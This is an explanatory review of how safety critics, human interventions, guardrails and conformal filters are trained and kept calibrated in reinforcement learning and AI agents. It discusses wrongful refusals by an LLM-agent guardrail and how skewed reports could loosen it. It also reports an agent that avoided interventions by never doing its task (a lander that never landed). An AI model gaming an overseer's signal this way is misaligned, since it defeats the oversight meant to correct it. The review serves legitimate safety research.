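An engineer who deploys a safety critic must decide whether to keep training it. Freezing the critic prevents forgetting but also leaves its errors uncorrected. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) compared a frozen critic with one that kept training, using a simulated Minitaur, a small four-legged robot.

Training had two phases. The robot first learned to walk at 0.3 m/s in a setting where falls were acceptable, and a safety critic learned alongside it. The robot then had to learn to walk at 0.4 m/s with as few falls as possible, while the critic screened its actions. The critic estimates the discounted probability of failure:

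$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\right]$$

Here $I(s)$ is 1 if the robot has fallen and 0 otherwise, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The discount $\gamma$ makes distant failures count for less. With the default discount of 0.7 and threshold of 0.1, an action that is certain to lead to a fall six steps ahead scores 0.12 and is blocked, but one that is certain to lead to a fall seven steps ahead scores 0.08 and is allowed.

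The score also depends on what the robot does next, which is why the critic becomes too pessimistic. Suppose a long stride sometimes makes the robot stumble. An untrained robot falls after most stumbles, so the critic learns that long strides are dangerous. A better robot would recover from the same stumble, but the old records still lead the critic to rate the stride as dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic on a small buffer of recent runs, collected while the critic was restricting the robot's actions. Lipton and colleagues kept old failures so that their agent would not become reckless, whereas here old failures were making the critic too strict. Both approaches can be right, because whether a state leads to failure depends partly on the skill of whoever is in control.

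During the second phase, the Minitaur fell about 5 per cent of the time, and a robot trained without any critic fell about three times as often, which shows the value of having a critic. To test the value of updating it, the researchers ran the Minitaur with and without online training of the critic. With online training, the robot fell less often on average in the first phase and earned much more task reward in the second. The researchers attribute the extra reward to a less pessimistic critic. They show these results only as curves, without numbers, and the comparison covers just one simulated robot, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

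The correction comes from actions the critic still allows, since it gets no direct evidence about those it blocks. If the robot now recovers from stumbles during permitted strides, the critic learns that stumbling is less serious than it was, and its scores for longer strides may fall too. In the first phase, the researchers helped this process by picking actions that scored just below the threshold, to gather data near the boundary. It also helped that a robot that falls 5 per cent of the time still produces plenty of failures to learn from. Even so, the caution did not always go away. When a simulated hand had to rotate a cube, the agent trained with this method dropped the cube least often of all those tested, but an agent without a critic did the task better.

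Freezing the critic is reasonable if engineers can anticipate the agent's errors well. Li and colleagues used a frozen critic with their robot arm and cut failures by an average of 43.6 per cent across four simulated tasks. The critic predicts a few steps ahead using a learned model of the arm's surroundings. For the simulated tasks, they trained it on failures produced by adding noise to the arm's starting policy, so that these would resemble the failures to come. But between about 880 and 3,400 episodes per task still ended in failure over a million steps of practice, and a critic that was still training could have learned from them.

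### Overestimating danger on purpose

Srinivasan and colleagues worked to make their critic less pessimistic. In the same year, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, made theirs more so. Their agent starts with no safe fallback and no map of the dangers, and receives only a signal when it has failed. An early critic will be wrong about many actions, and they wanted it to err towards caution. They train it by minimising this loss:

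$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim D}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big]$$

The last term is ordinary training, which pulls the predicted danger $Q$ towards a target $y$ computed from recorded outcomes. The bracket lowers the predicted danger of actions in the log $D$ and raises it for actions that the current policy $\pi$ would choose, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. If the policy chooses exactly what is in the log, the two parts cancel. If each score could move independently, as in a table, the loss would be smallest at

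$$Q(s,a) = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where $\beta(a \mid s)$ is how often the log contains the action in that state. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the value the researchers used, an action that the policy proposes twice as often as it appears in the log gets 0.5 added to its predicted probability of failure.

This is sensible for an action that is merely new, but it can make the filter stricter about an action it already blocks. The policy may keep proposing the action, but the block keeps examples of it out of the log, so the ratio grows and the score rises towards its cap of 1. In practice the effect must be much weaker, because Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 5 and saw nearly the same performance. Neural networks don't adjust each score separately, and this agent also learns to stop proposing actions with high scores, which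 brings the two frequencies closer again.

On five simulated tasks, including a walking robot and an arm pushing a block, the method reduced the rate of failures by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier approaches, with comparable or better task reward. A stricter limit on failures led to fewer of them but slowed progress on the task. The screening was already very strict: with the settings the researchers used for most tasks, and no failures in the previous round of training, an action passed only if its score was at most 0.0003. The researchers note that a critic that greatly overestimated danger would reject every action, and the agent would stop. To prevent this, the program draws at most 100 candidate actions and, if none passes, takes the one with the lowest score. The agent then carries out an action that its critic has scored as unsafe. Early in training, when the critic is least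 accurate, this exception was one reason the agent exceeded its failure limit.

### Fear and pessimism since 2025

Newer fear models are designed to work without learning from the agent's own deaths. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) gave their model 38 short examples of approaching a danger and 38 of moving elsewhere. The agent had to walk along a simulated pavement to a goal. Stepping into the road ended the episode but carried no penalty, so ordinary training gave no sign that the road was bad. The fear model penalized the agent whenever its recent views were similar enough to the dangerous examples, and the researchers varied this similarity threshold.

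| Fear model | Average steps per episode (at most 150) | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 0 |
| Earlier design, always some penalty | 61 | 0.000 |
| Low threshold (0.25) | 129 | 0.001 |
| Middle threshold (0.60) | 135 | 0.000 |
| High threshold (0.95) | 108 | 0.001 |

At the low and middle thresholds, the agent survived longer than it did without fear, but it almost never reached the goal. A method that started from a known good policy earned 0.769. A fear signal that is never zero can make an agent less safe. The earlier design in the second row compared single images and always gave at least a small penalty. Each extra step added to the agent's penalty, so its best option was to end the episode quickly by walking into the road.

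Two papers adjust how fear affects learning. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) stores unsafe states in a "flashbulb memory" and penalizes any state that resembles them. The method is meant for critics that underestimate danger, but like Lipton's danger buffer, the memory can hold only dangers the agent has already met. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lets a driving agent enter frightening situations as long as its average fear stays within a tolerable range. Only actual safety violations carry a penalty that no amount of reward can offset. Allowing some fear lets the agent collect data near the boundary, which a hard block at the same level would prevent.

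Pessimism can also build up in the part of the system that pursues the task. *Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a driving policy behind a filter built from control barrier functions and a prescribed model of the car. The filter doesn't learn, so its boundary can't drift. But the policy's estimates of future reward are deliberately low for untested actions, and with continued training they can undervalue behaviour that already works. The method uses recorded outcomes to limit this. If the car collected a total reward of 300 after some point, training lowers estimates above 300 and largely leaves lower ones alone. The method also credits each outcome to the action the car carried out after any correction, which avoids the logging error in the braking example.

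In simulation, the full system earned an average return of 352.3, and the filter corrected 0.72 per cent of its actions. Without the limit on pessimism, the return was 338.0 and the correction rate was 2.50 per cent. A learned safety critic could use the same idea by not scoring an action as dangerous if it has repeatedly ended well in the recorded data. This would limit pessimism about actions the filter allows, but not about those it blocks.

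As corrections become rarer, the system also gives them less weight in training so that the policy can learn to drive better than the filter. This recreates the conditions in which the Q-network forgot the edge of the hill. In an early check on a real vehicle with the filter switched off, the final policy completed 19 of 20 runs through a bend with two obstacles that it had never trained on. If it forgot later, the filter would still correct its mistakes as long as the prescribed model of the car remained accurate.

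## Human corrections that become rare after deployment

In the Atari experiment, the human overseer left permanently after the first few hours. Some later systems keep people involved for as long as the robot operates, so it can keep learning from their corrections. The new examples should help prevent forgetting. But as the robot learns, it needs fewer corrections, so new examples become rarer, much as they did when the Pong agent stopped approaching the forbidden zone.

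### Giving corrections more weight

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system in which a person watches a robot arm work and takes over by remote control when it makes a mistake or is about to. The person acts as the safety filter, and the robot's own policy is the nominal policy. With this help, the robot completes every task, such as fitting gears onto shafts or packing a coffee pod. Between rounds of work, the researchers retrain the policy to imitate the actions in a growing dataset.

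The store holds four kinds of action: demonstrations that a person gave at the start, the robot's ordinary actions, the person's corrections, and the 15 robot actions just before each correction. Those 15 actions take about two seconds, which was the operator's average reaction time, so they probably include the mistake. Plain imitation would copy the mistake too. Sirius avoids this by giving each action a weight that depends on its kind, $c$:

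$$w(c) = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}$$

Here $P(c)$ is this kind's share of the store, and $P^*(c)$ is the share the researchers want it to have in training. They set $P^*$ to one half for corrections and to zero for the actions just before them. Demonstrations keep the share they have in the store, and ordinary robot actions get the rest.

Suppose the store holds 2,000 demonstration actions, 500 corrections, 300 actions from just before a correction and 7,200 ordinary robot actions. Each correction has a weight of 10 and each ordinary action a weight of about 0.42, so one correction counts as much as 24 ordinary actions. If corrections later make up only 1 per cent of the store, their weight rises to 50. Half of the training then depends on very few corrections, and therefore on the habits of whoever made them. In these experiments, each task had a single operator.

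Sirius beat the best earlier methods by 8 per cent in simulation and 27 per cent on real robots, and the share of actions under human control fell from round to round. Each round ran until the operator had supplied a fixed number of new corrections, equal to a third of the original demonstration data, so rounds had to get longer as that share fell. If the share drops from 20 to 5 per cent, the robot must work four times as long to collect the same number.

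By the third round, the store for one simulated task held more than 3,000 attempts. Liu and colleagues capped it at 500 and compared five rules for choosing what to discard: the oldest attempts first, the newest, a random selection, those with the most interventions, and those with the fewest. Only discarding the attempts with the fewest interventions matched or beat keeping everything, and it also halved the training time. Deleting by age did worse, and the researchers suggest that valuable corrections can come from any stage of deployment.

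This rule would also protect a safety filter from the loosening in the braking example, where the company deleted its old crash records. But the rule discards uneventful successes, which are evidence of what is safe. Trouble would be far more common in the remaining data than in practice, so a filter trained on that data could become too cautious.

### Calling for help only when the robot seems to be failing

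Sirius needs someone to watch the robot all the time. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which several robots share human operators, and a failure detector called FLOAT determines when to call an operator. The robot's policy converts each camera image into a list of numbers. FLOAT measures the distance between the sequence of these lists so far and the closest sequence from human demonstrations. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system queues a request for help. The system sets the threshold from the distances measured on successful attempts and adjusts it after missed failures and false alarms.

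By the time the operator responds, the robot may have tipped over a cup of marbles. The system therefore moves the arm back to where it was when the distance was last no more than a fifth of its current value. The operator puts the objects back in place and takes over from there, so the store gains an example of how to do the part that went wrong.

The researchers tested ARMADA on four real tasks, including hanging a mug and folding a towel. Over three rounds, its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. Part of this gap exists because ARMADA needed more human help than Sirius in the first round, due to the rewinding, so its rate had further to fall. But its success rate also improved more than four times as much as Sirius's.

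A fall of this size leaves far fewer corrections to learn from. If people had controlled the robot for 35 per cent of the time at first, they would now control it for 11.7 per cent, and the robot would have to work three times as long to collect the same number of corrections. Using more robots can make up for this. In a towel-folding test, three robots working in parallel gathered more than twice as much correction data as one robot in the same time.

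The remaining corrections may also be less useful. Many of the failures that persisted after training were perception errors, in which the policy misjudged how far the mug was rotated or how deeply the gripper held it. Yu, Lv and colleagues conclude that showing the robot the right movement cannot fully fix such errors.

False alarms also become a larger problem as the robot improves. FLOAT's accuracy averaged nearly 95 per cent over the four tasks, but in one comparison on the mug task it raised an alarm in only 78 per cent of failed attempts and also in 18 per cent of successful ones. The table applies these two rates to 1,000 attempts, assuming they stay the same as the robot improves.

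| Attempts that fail | Alarms | Alarms that are real | Failures with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 478 | 390 (82%) | 110 |
| 5% | 206 | 39 (19%) | 11 |

With the better robot, four out of five calls to the operator are for attempts that would have succeeded anyway. An operator who takes over immediately never learns this, and a misleading intervention is added to the log.

### What a missing intervention means

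An intervention shows that somebody objected to what the robot was doing at a particular moment. If nobody intervened, the robot may have acted well, but the person may also have missed the mistake, reacted too late or decided that it didn't matter. How far the absence of an intervention should reduce our estimate of the danger depends on how reliably people step in:

$$\frac{P(\text{danger} \mid \text{none})}{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{none})} = \frac{1-c}{1-f} \times \frac{P(\text{danger})}{P(\text{safe})}$$

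Here "none" means no intervention, $c$ is the chance that a person intervenes when an action is dangerous, and $f$ is the chance that they intervene when it is safe. Suppose an attentive operator has a $c$ of 0.8 and an $f$ of 0.02. If they don't intervene, the odds that the action is dangerous fall to about a fifth of what they were. If the same operator divides their time between four robots, both chances fall to a quarter, and not intervening lowers the odds by only about 20 per cent. An intervention still multiplies the odds by $c/f$, or 40. Spreading people more thinly therefore weakens the evidence from uneventful operation much more than the evidence from each intervention.

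Automated driving has reached a stage where takeovers are rare and often impossible. Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report each time a safety driver takes over because of a technical failure or another concern. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), an announcement by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, test cars covered that distance in the year to November 2025. A campaign group's summary of the same data, Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers*, gives these figures for three companies:

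| Company | Test miles | Takeovers | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The Pong classifier needed 120 dangerous examples. At Waymo's rate, collecting that many takeovers would require about 2.3 million miles of driving.

The rate has not fallen steadily. Waymo drove 13,219 miles per takeover in 2019 (Claims Journal, 2020) and about 29,945 in the following reporting year (Crowe, 2021, *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*). These numbers are a poor measure of progress because they depend on where and how a company tests. The California DMV warns that its reports are not designed for comparing companies. The reports also leave out all driving under deployment permits, which cover regular service.

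That omission is large, since Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 alone (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). No safety driver was present to take over, so the lack of takeovers on those rides is not evidence of safety. Evidence of mistakes must come from other sources, such as incidents on the road. In November 2026, the state barred Waymo's cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*) after robotaxis drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

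In February 2026, the California DMV proposed replacing takeover reports with other measures. One is hard braking by test cars, with or without a safety driver. On roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, companies would report any braking harder than 5 m/s² that lasts at least half a second and slows the car by 3 m/s or more. Some of these events will be near-failures, and a car can record them with nobody on board.

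### Avoiding interventions without doing the task

A common way to teach a robot from interventions is to penalize it for each one, as Saunders and colleagues did. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) examines how much a robot can learn from this penalty alone.

They describe each policy by $d(s,a)$, the frequency with which it takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later moments counting for less. The descriptions of all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat sides, though usually in many more than three dimensions. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the probability that a person intervenes, the policy's rate of interventions is

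$$\mathcal{I}(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$$

This is a linear function, so on a polytope it takes its lowest value on a face, which may be a single corner, an edge or an entire side. If the person intervenes whenever the robot departs from the best action, the face is a single point and avoiding interventions is enough to learn the task. If the person blocks only one bad action in one state, the face contains a huge range of policies, many of them poor.

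Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the interventions are by the gap in true reward $r^*$ between the best and worst policies on this face, $\mathcal{D}_{\min}$:

$$\sup_{d,\,d' \in \mathcal{D}_{\min}} \langle d - d',\, r^* \rangle$$

A small gap means any policy that avoids interventions does the task well. In the braking example, the nervous test driver took over at every speed above 15 m/s. A car that approaches at 15 m/s and a car that never moves both avoid takeovers, so the gap is 15 if the reward is the car's speed. If the driver also took over at speeds below 14 m/s, the gap would be 1.

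The researchers demonstrate the problem with a simulated lunar lander. An overseer intervenes when the lander descends too fast near the ground. An earlier method, RLIF, learns only to avoid interventions. The lander it trained did this by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

Their remedy, called RIFT, starts from a prior policy $\pi_0$ that already knows something about the task, usually from imitating demonstrations. It then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

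$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \Big( -\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big] \Big)\right]$$

The first term penalizes interventions. The second, weighted by $\omega$ (0.001 for the lander), penalizes differences between the new policy's action probabilities and the prior's. When $\omega$ is small, RIFT chooses a policy that stays close to the prior from among those that avoid interventions. The researchers prove that the best policy under this objective never causes more interventions than the prior did, and causes fewer unless the prior already caused as few as possible.

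RIFT's advantage was largest when interventions carried little information and the prior was good. The researchers also tested the lander with an unreliable overseer and measured how often it then landed successfully on its own:

| Overseer | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and accurate | 62–66% | 99% |
| Intervenes 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the moments that call for intervention | 20% | 95% |
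| Nearly always stops a good attempt by mistake (99%) | 59% | 61% |

RIFT worked well despite missed interventions, but not when false ones were very frequent. A missed intervention weakens the penalty, but the lander can make the same mistake many times over 2.5 million training steps and will sometimes be caught. A false intervention ends the attempt, so the lander never experiences what would have come next.

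The misses in this test were random, however. An overseer who always overlooks the same danger will never produce a record of it, no matter how long training lasts. Something similar happened when the researchers based interventions only on the lander's horizontal position or movement. Some RIFT landers then crashed into the ground because the overseer's rule did not penalize crashes.

The prior also has to contain information that the interventions lack. A prior trained only on interventions landed successfully almost half the time, and RIFT did not meaningfully improve it. All the overseers in these experiments were simulated, so the results don't show how RIFT would handle a real person's uneven attention.

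RIFT can make a robot useful under an overseer who is too cautious, but it doesn't correct the caution. In one test, the overseer objected even to descents that an expert lander would make. RIFT learned to come down more slowly than the expert, and sometimes circled back for a second try. This solves the task well, but it produces no evidence about whether the expert's faster descent was safe.

### User reports about a software guardrail

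A person whose request a software filter wrongly refuses can complain, which gives the filter's designers a source of evidence about wrongful blocks that the braking car lacked. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses such reports to improve a guardrail, a safety filter that decides whether an AI agent built on a language model may take an action, such as passing on someone's private information. LiSA keeps the guardrail's underlying model fixed and adds a memory of written rules.

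At the end of each day, a language model turns the reported mistakes into broad rules, each with a recommendation to allow or refuse. One rule allows people in confidential jobs to share public information, such as event schedules. A broad rule can be wrong in some cases, so LiSA also looks for groups of similar cases with different correct answers and writes narrower rules for them. In one group, it was acceptable to tell others that a friend had attended a public lecture if the event was an interfaith dialogue, but not if it was a meeting of a radical fringe group.

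A broad rule affects decisions only after enough reports have supported it. If $s$ reports support a rule and $c$ contradict it, LiSA computes its confidence as

$$\text{Conf} = Q_{0.05}\big(\text{Beta}(1+s,\,1+c)\big)$$

This is a cautious estimate of how often the rule is right. It assumes at first that every accuracy is equally likely, then gives a value that the true accuracy exceeds with 95 per cent probability. With $s$ supporting reports and no contradictions, the estimate is $0.05^{1/(s+1)}$, which is 0.22 for one report, 0.549 for four and 0.61 for five. The threshold is 0.55, so a rule needs five supporting reports, or seven if one report contradicts it. Local rules skip this test because they are meant to draw attention to cases where the evidence conflicts.

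The researchers simulated five to ten days of use on three benchmarks, two about privacy and one about harmful actions by agents. They scored each method by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the allow and refuse categories. In some runs, they randomly flipped some of the reported labels to simulate user mistakes.

| Method | No labels flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
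|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed guardrail | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Synapse (retrieves similar past cases) | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| ReasoningBank (broad rules only) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

Local rules mattered most when the reports were accurate, and removing them lowered LiSA's score from 0.962 to 0.931. Removing the confidence test made little difference with accurate reports, but it cut the score from 0.917 to 0.854 when 20 per cent of labels were flipped.

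In the simulation, a report followed every time the guardrail wrongly refused or wrongly allowed something. Feedback was scarce only because correct decisions produced no reports. These results therefore don't show that real users report both kinds of mistake. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that reports from live use may be delayed, correlated or systematically wrong.

Real reports could easily be skewed in the opposite direction from the braking example. A user whose legitimate request is refused notices at once and has a reason to complain. If the agent wrongly shares a patient's diagnosis, the user may be satisfied, and the patient may never find out. Suppose the guardrail makes 100 mistakes of each kind, and users report 30 of the wrongful refusals but only 5 of the wrongful permissions. LiSA then receives six times as many complaints about excessive strictness as about excessive leniency,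 and the guardrail could loosen even if the original balance was right.

The confidence test would not reliably prevent this, because LiSA sets a new rule's initial support to the number of that day's reports with the same correct label, whether or not they concern the same subject. If eight users complain about wrongful refusals on a day when nobody reports a wrongful permission, every new rule that allows something starts with eight supporting reports and a confidence of 0.72, and takes effect immediately. The tests with randomly flipped labels don't cover this case, because random flips don't systematically leave out one kind of mistake.

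Operators can set separate thresholds for the two kinds of rule. At a threshold of 0.8, a rule that allows actions would need 13 supporting reports and no contradictions. This would slow the loosening but also delay correcting genuine wrongful refusals. Kim and colleagues offer separate thresholds as an option and do not claim to have shown that they control the balance between the two kinds of error.

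## Filters that adjust their threshold from their own prediction errors

LiSA could correct wrongful refusals because users reported them. A robot's filter rarely gets such reports, but at every step it can compare the safety value it predicted for an action with the value it computes after the robot takes that action. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses this comparison to adjust the filter's threshold while the robot runs. Its method, Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi), builds on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past errors to set a margin for future ones.

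ACoFi starts with a trained safety critic. Its score $Q(y,u)$ estimates how close the system will come to failure if it takes action $u$ in state $y$ and then acts as safely as it can. Higher scores mean safer actions, and a negative score predicts failure. Training also produces a safe policy, which picks the action with the highest score. Engineers usually let the nominal policy act as long as its action scores above a small constant, such as 0.1, and otherwise hand control to the safe policy. The same constant applies in every state, including those where the critic had little training data and its scores are unreliable.

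### How the threshold moves

After each step, the filter computes the safety value again, using the state the system has reached:

$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\,l(y_t) + \gamma \min\{\,l(y_t),\ V(y_{t+1})\,\}$$

Here $l(y_t)$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle before the step, $V(y_{t+1})$ is the critic's best score in the new state, and the discount $\gamma$ is 0.98. The filter stores the amount by which the earlier prediction exceeded $R_t$, or zero if the prediction was lower, because only overestimates endanger the system.

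The filter then takes a margin from this history, large enough to cover a share $1-\alpha_t$ of the stored values, and adds it to the switching threshold. The rate $\alpha_t$ changes after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

The term $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest overestimate exceeded the margin (a miss) and 0 otherwise. The user chooses the target miss rate $\alpha$ and the step size $\lambda$. In one experiment, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, so a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and a step without a miss raises it by 0.01. A lower $\alpha_t$ means a larger margin.

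Suppose the history holds ten zeros and the nine overestimates 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and $\alpha_t$ is 0.2. The margin is then the 16th smallest of the 19 values, which is 0.6. Three steps might go as follows:

| Step | Predicted value | Value one step later | Overestimate | Margin | Miss | New $\alpha_t$ | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 | 0.8 |
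| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | No | 0.17 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.8 | No | 0.18 | 0.7 |

If misses push $\alpha_t$ down to nearly zero, the margin becomes infinite and the safe policy takes over. No overestimate can exceed an infinite margin, so $\alpha_t$ must then rise again. This limits the average miss rate over $T$ steps:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t \le \alpha + \frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\} + \lambda}{T\lambda}$$

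If $\alpha_1$ is also 0.2, the last term is 0.017 after 1,000 steps, so at most 21.7 per cent of the steps can be misses. The bound holds no matter how poor the critic is or how the system's behaviour changes. Huriot and colleagues call it a soft guarantee because it limits how often the predictions fail but doesn't rule out failure at any particular moment.

### Safer by the critic's own measure

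The researchers first tested ACoFi on a Dubins car, a simplified car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The simulated car had to reach a goal five times without driving through two obstacles, and its nominal policy ignored the obstacles. Three of the four conditions included random disturbances that were absent from the critic's training. The table gives averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps. A low-value step is one where the critic's value for the car's state was 0.1 or less.

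| Disturbance | Low-value steps, no filter | Low-value steps, fixed threshold | Low-value steps, ACoFi | Steps under safe policy, fixed threshold | Steps under safe policy, ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

The car always reached its goals, so the extra caution did little harm. The second test used a harder driving task from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulations for safe learning. Over 1,000 steps, the car spent 287 in states with a negative value when it had no filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and 36 with ACoFi at the same target rate of 0.2. It reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter but only about 1.2 with either filter. ACoFi obstructed the car no more than the fixed threshold did, but both kept it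 from most of the goals it could otherwise reach.

These counts are based on the critic's values, not on collisions. They show that ACoFi keeps the car in states with high critic values, which makes the car safer only if those values are roughly right. Huriot and colleagues assume that errors in the learned values correlate with changes in true safety.

That assumption can fail, because an estimate can be consistent from one step to the next and still be wrong. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) analyse this problem for functions that predict future reward in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* If such a function is too high by 100 everywhere and the discount is 0.99, each prediction differs from the one-step check by only 1, because the check is itself too high by 99. They also prove that when relevant transitions are missing from the data, a function can pass the check perfectly on every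 recorded step and still be wrong by any amount.

The car from the braking example shows how this could affect ACoFi. At 20 m/s and 10 metres from the wall, it is certain to crash. Suppose the critic wrongly gives it a safety value of 5, and gives 5 again after the next step. The recomputed value is 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 5 = 5.1, so the filter records no overestimate. Because $R_t$ can never exceed the distance to the wall, the filter eventually detects the error, but only when the car is less than 5 metres away. The car needed to start braking 25 metres from the wall.

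ACoFi also gets one-sided feedback. When the safe policy takes over, the next comparison tests the prediction for the safe policy's action, not the one it replaced. The margin can still shrink, and about 80 consecutive steps without a miss will bring it from its starting level to zero. But a zero margin only returns the filter to roughly the critic's own boundary, even if that boundary is too cautious.

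An average over all steps is also a weak guarantee near a boundary that the system seldom visits. If a car spends 990 of 1,000 steps in open space and 10 near an obstacle, its filter could miss on all 10 and still have a miss rate of 1 per cent. Predictions are easy in open space, so a long drive there can shrink the margin just before the car reaches the obstacle.

### Calibration data from a different filter

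Comparing the critic's predictions with actual outcomes avoids checking the critic against itself. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) did this in a simulated overtaking task. They sampled 10,000 states, ran the safe policy from each, and measured how far the critic had overestimated the result. They then used these errors to set a fixed margin before deployment. Conformal prediction guarantees that a new error will stay within such a margin with a chosen probability, provided the new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases.

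The margin can break that condition. The researchers collected their calibration data with a filter that switched when the predicted value fell to zero. Once they added the margin, the filter switched earlier, while the car was still far from other vehicles. The car then visited states that differed from those in the calibration data and that the safe policy had rarely trained on.

In 50 trials per setting, stricter thresholds did not steadily reduce violations (crashes and departures from the road). At one target error rate, violations occurred in 22 per cent of trials using the critic with the largest margin (2.37), 2 per cent using the critic with the smallest (0.87), and 46 per cent using the nominal policy alone. Tabbara and colleagues attribute this to the change in visited states and the small number of trials. But a critic gets a large margin when its predictions are poor, so the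 safe policy trained with it may also have been poor.

A valid guarantee comes from fixing the threshold, running the complete system from new starting states, and counting the failures. With $k$ failures in $N$ runs, the estimated probability of a safe run averages $(N-k)/(N+1)$, so two failures in 50 runs would give 94 per cent. This estimate applies to the system that engineers will deploy, but they need new runs if they change the threshold again.

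A margin calculated only from safe data can even make a system unsafe. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give an example in which a system is safe as long as its position $x$ stays at or above zero. A positive command lowers $x$, but the filter's model predicts that it raises $x$. Every calibration run uses a command of −0.3, which moves the system away from danger. The model's errors in those runs give a margin of about 1.34, which reflects their size but not their direction. To satisfy this margin under its model, the filter then requires a command of at least 0.84 throughout the starting region, which drives $x$ below zero in every run.

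Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose changing the margin gradually, with new calibration data in each round:

$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,|r_{j+1} - r_j|$$

Here $r_j$ is the margin used in round $j$, and $q_j$ is the margin that the errors in that round would justify. The constant $\kappa$ limits how much the errors can grow for each unit of change in the margin. If $r_j$ is 1, $q_j$ is 0.6, and $\kappa$ is 0.25, the smallest permitted new margin is 0.68. The extra 0.08 allows for the change in behaviour that the new margin will cause.

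If $\kappa$ is below one third, the margins settle near a value that fits the errors the system makes while using that value. But the calculated $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the length of a run, so it may be too large to be useful for long tasks. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead reweights the old calibration cases to reflect the new policy's behaviour. This avoids collecting another dataset, but reweighting cannot supply cases missing from the old data.

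### What matching data leave out

Another answer to this problem is that enough retraining removes it. Tabbara and Sibai (2025) set out the argument in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*. Engineers repeatedly deploy the filter, record data and refit the filter until it stops changing. The training states then match the states the system will visit in deployment, so standard statistical bounds apply to the filter's errors. For this kind of training, Tabbara and Sibai cite *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023), which tested learned filters on simulated systems as complex as an F-16 jet with 16 state variables.

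The argument is correct about the states the system visits. For the braking car with a limit of 15 m/s, speeds range from 0 to 15 in both training and deployment, so the two match. If 1,000 approaches pass without a crash, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of future approaches will end in one. This is good evidence that the filter is safe. But the safe speeds between 15 and 20 never occur, so mistakes about them don't count as errors in the bound.

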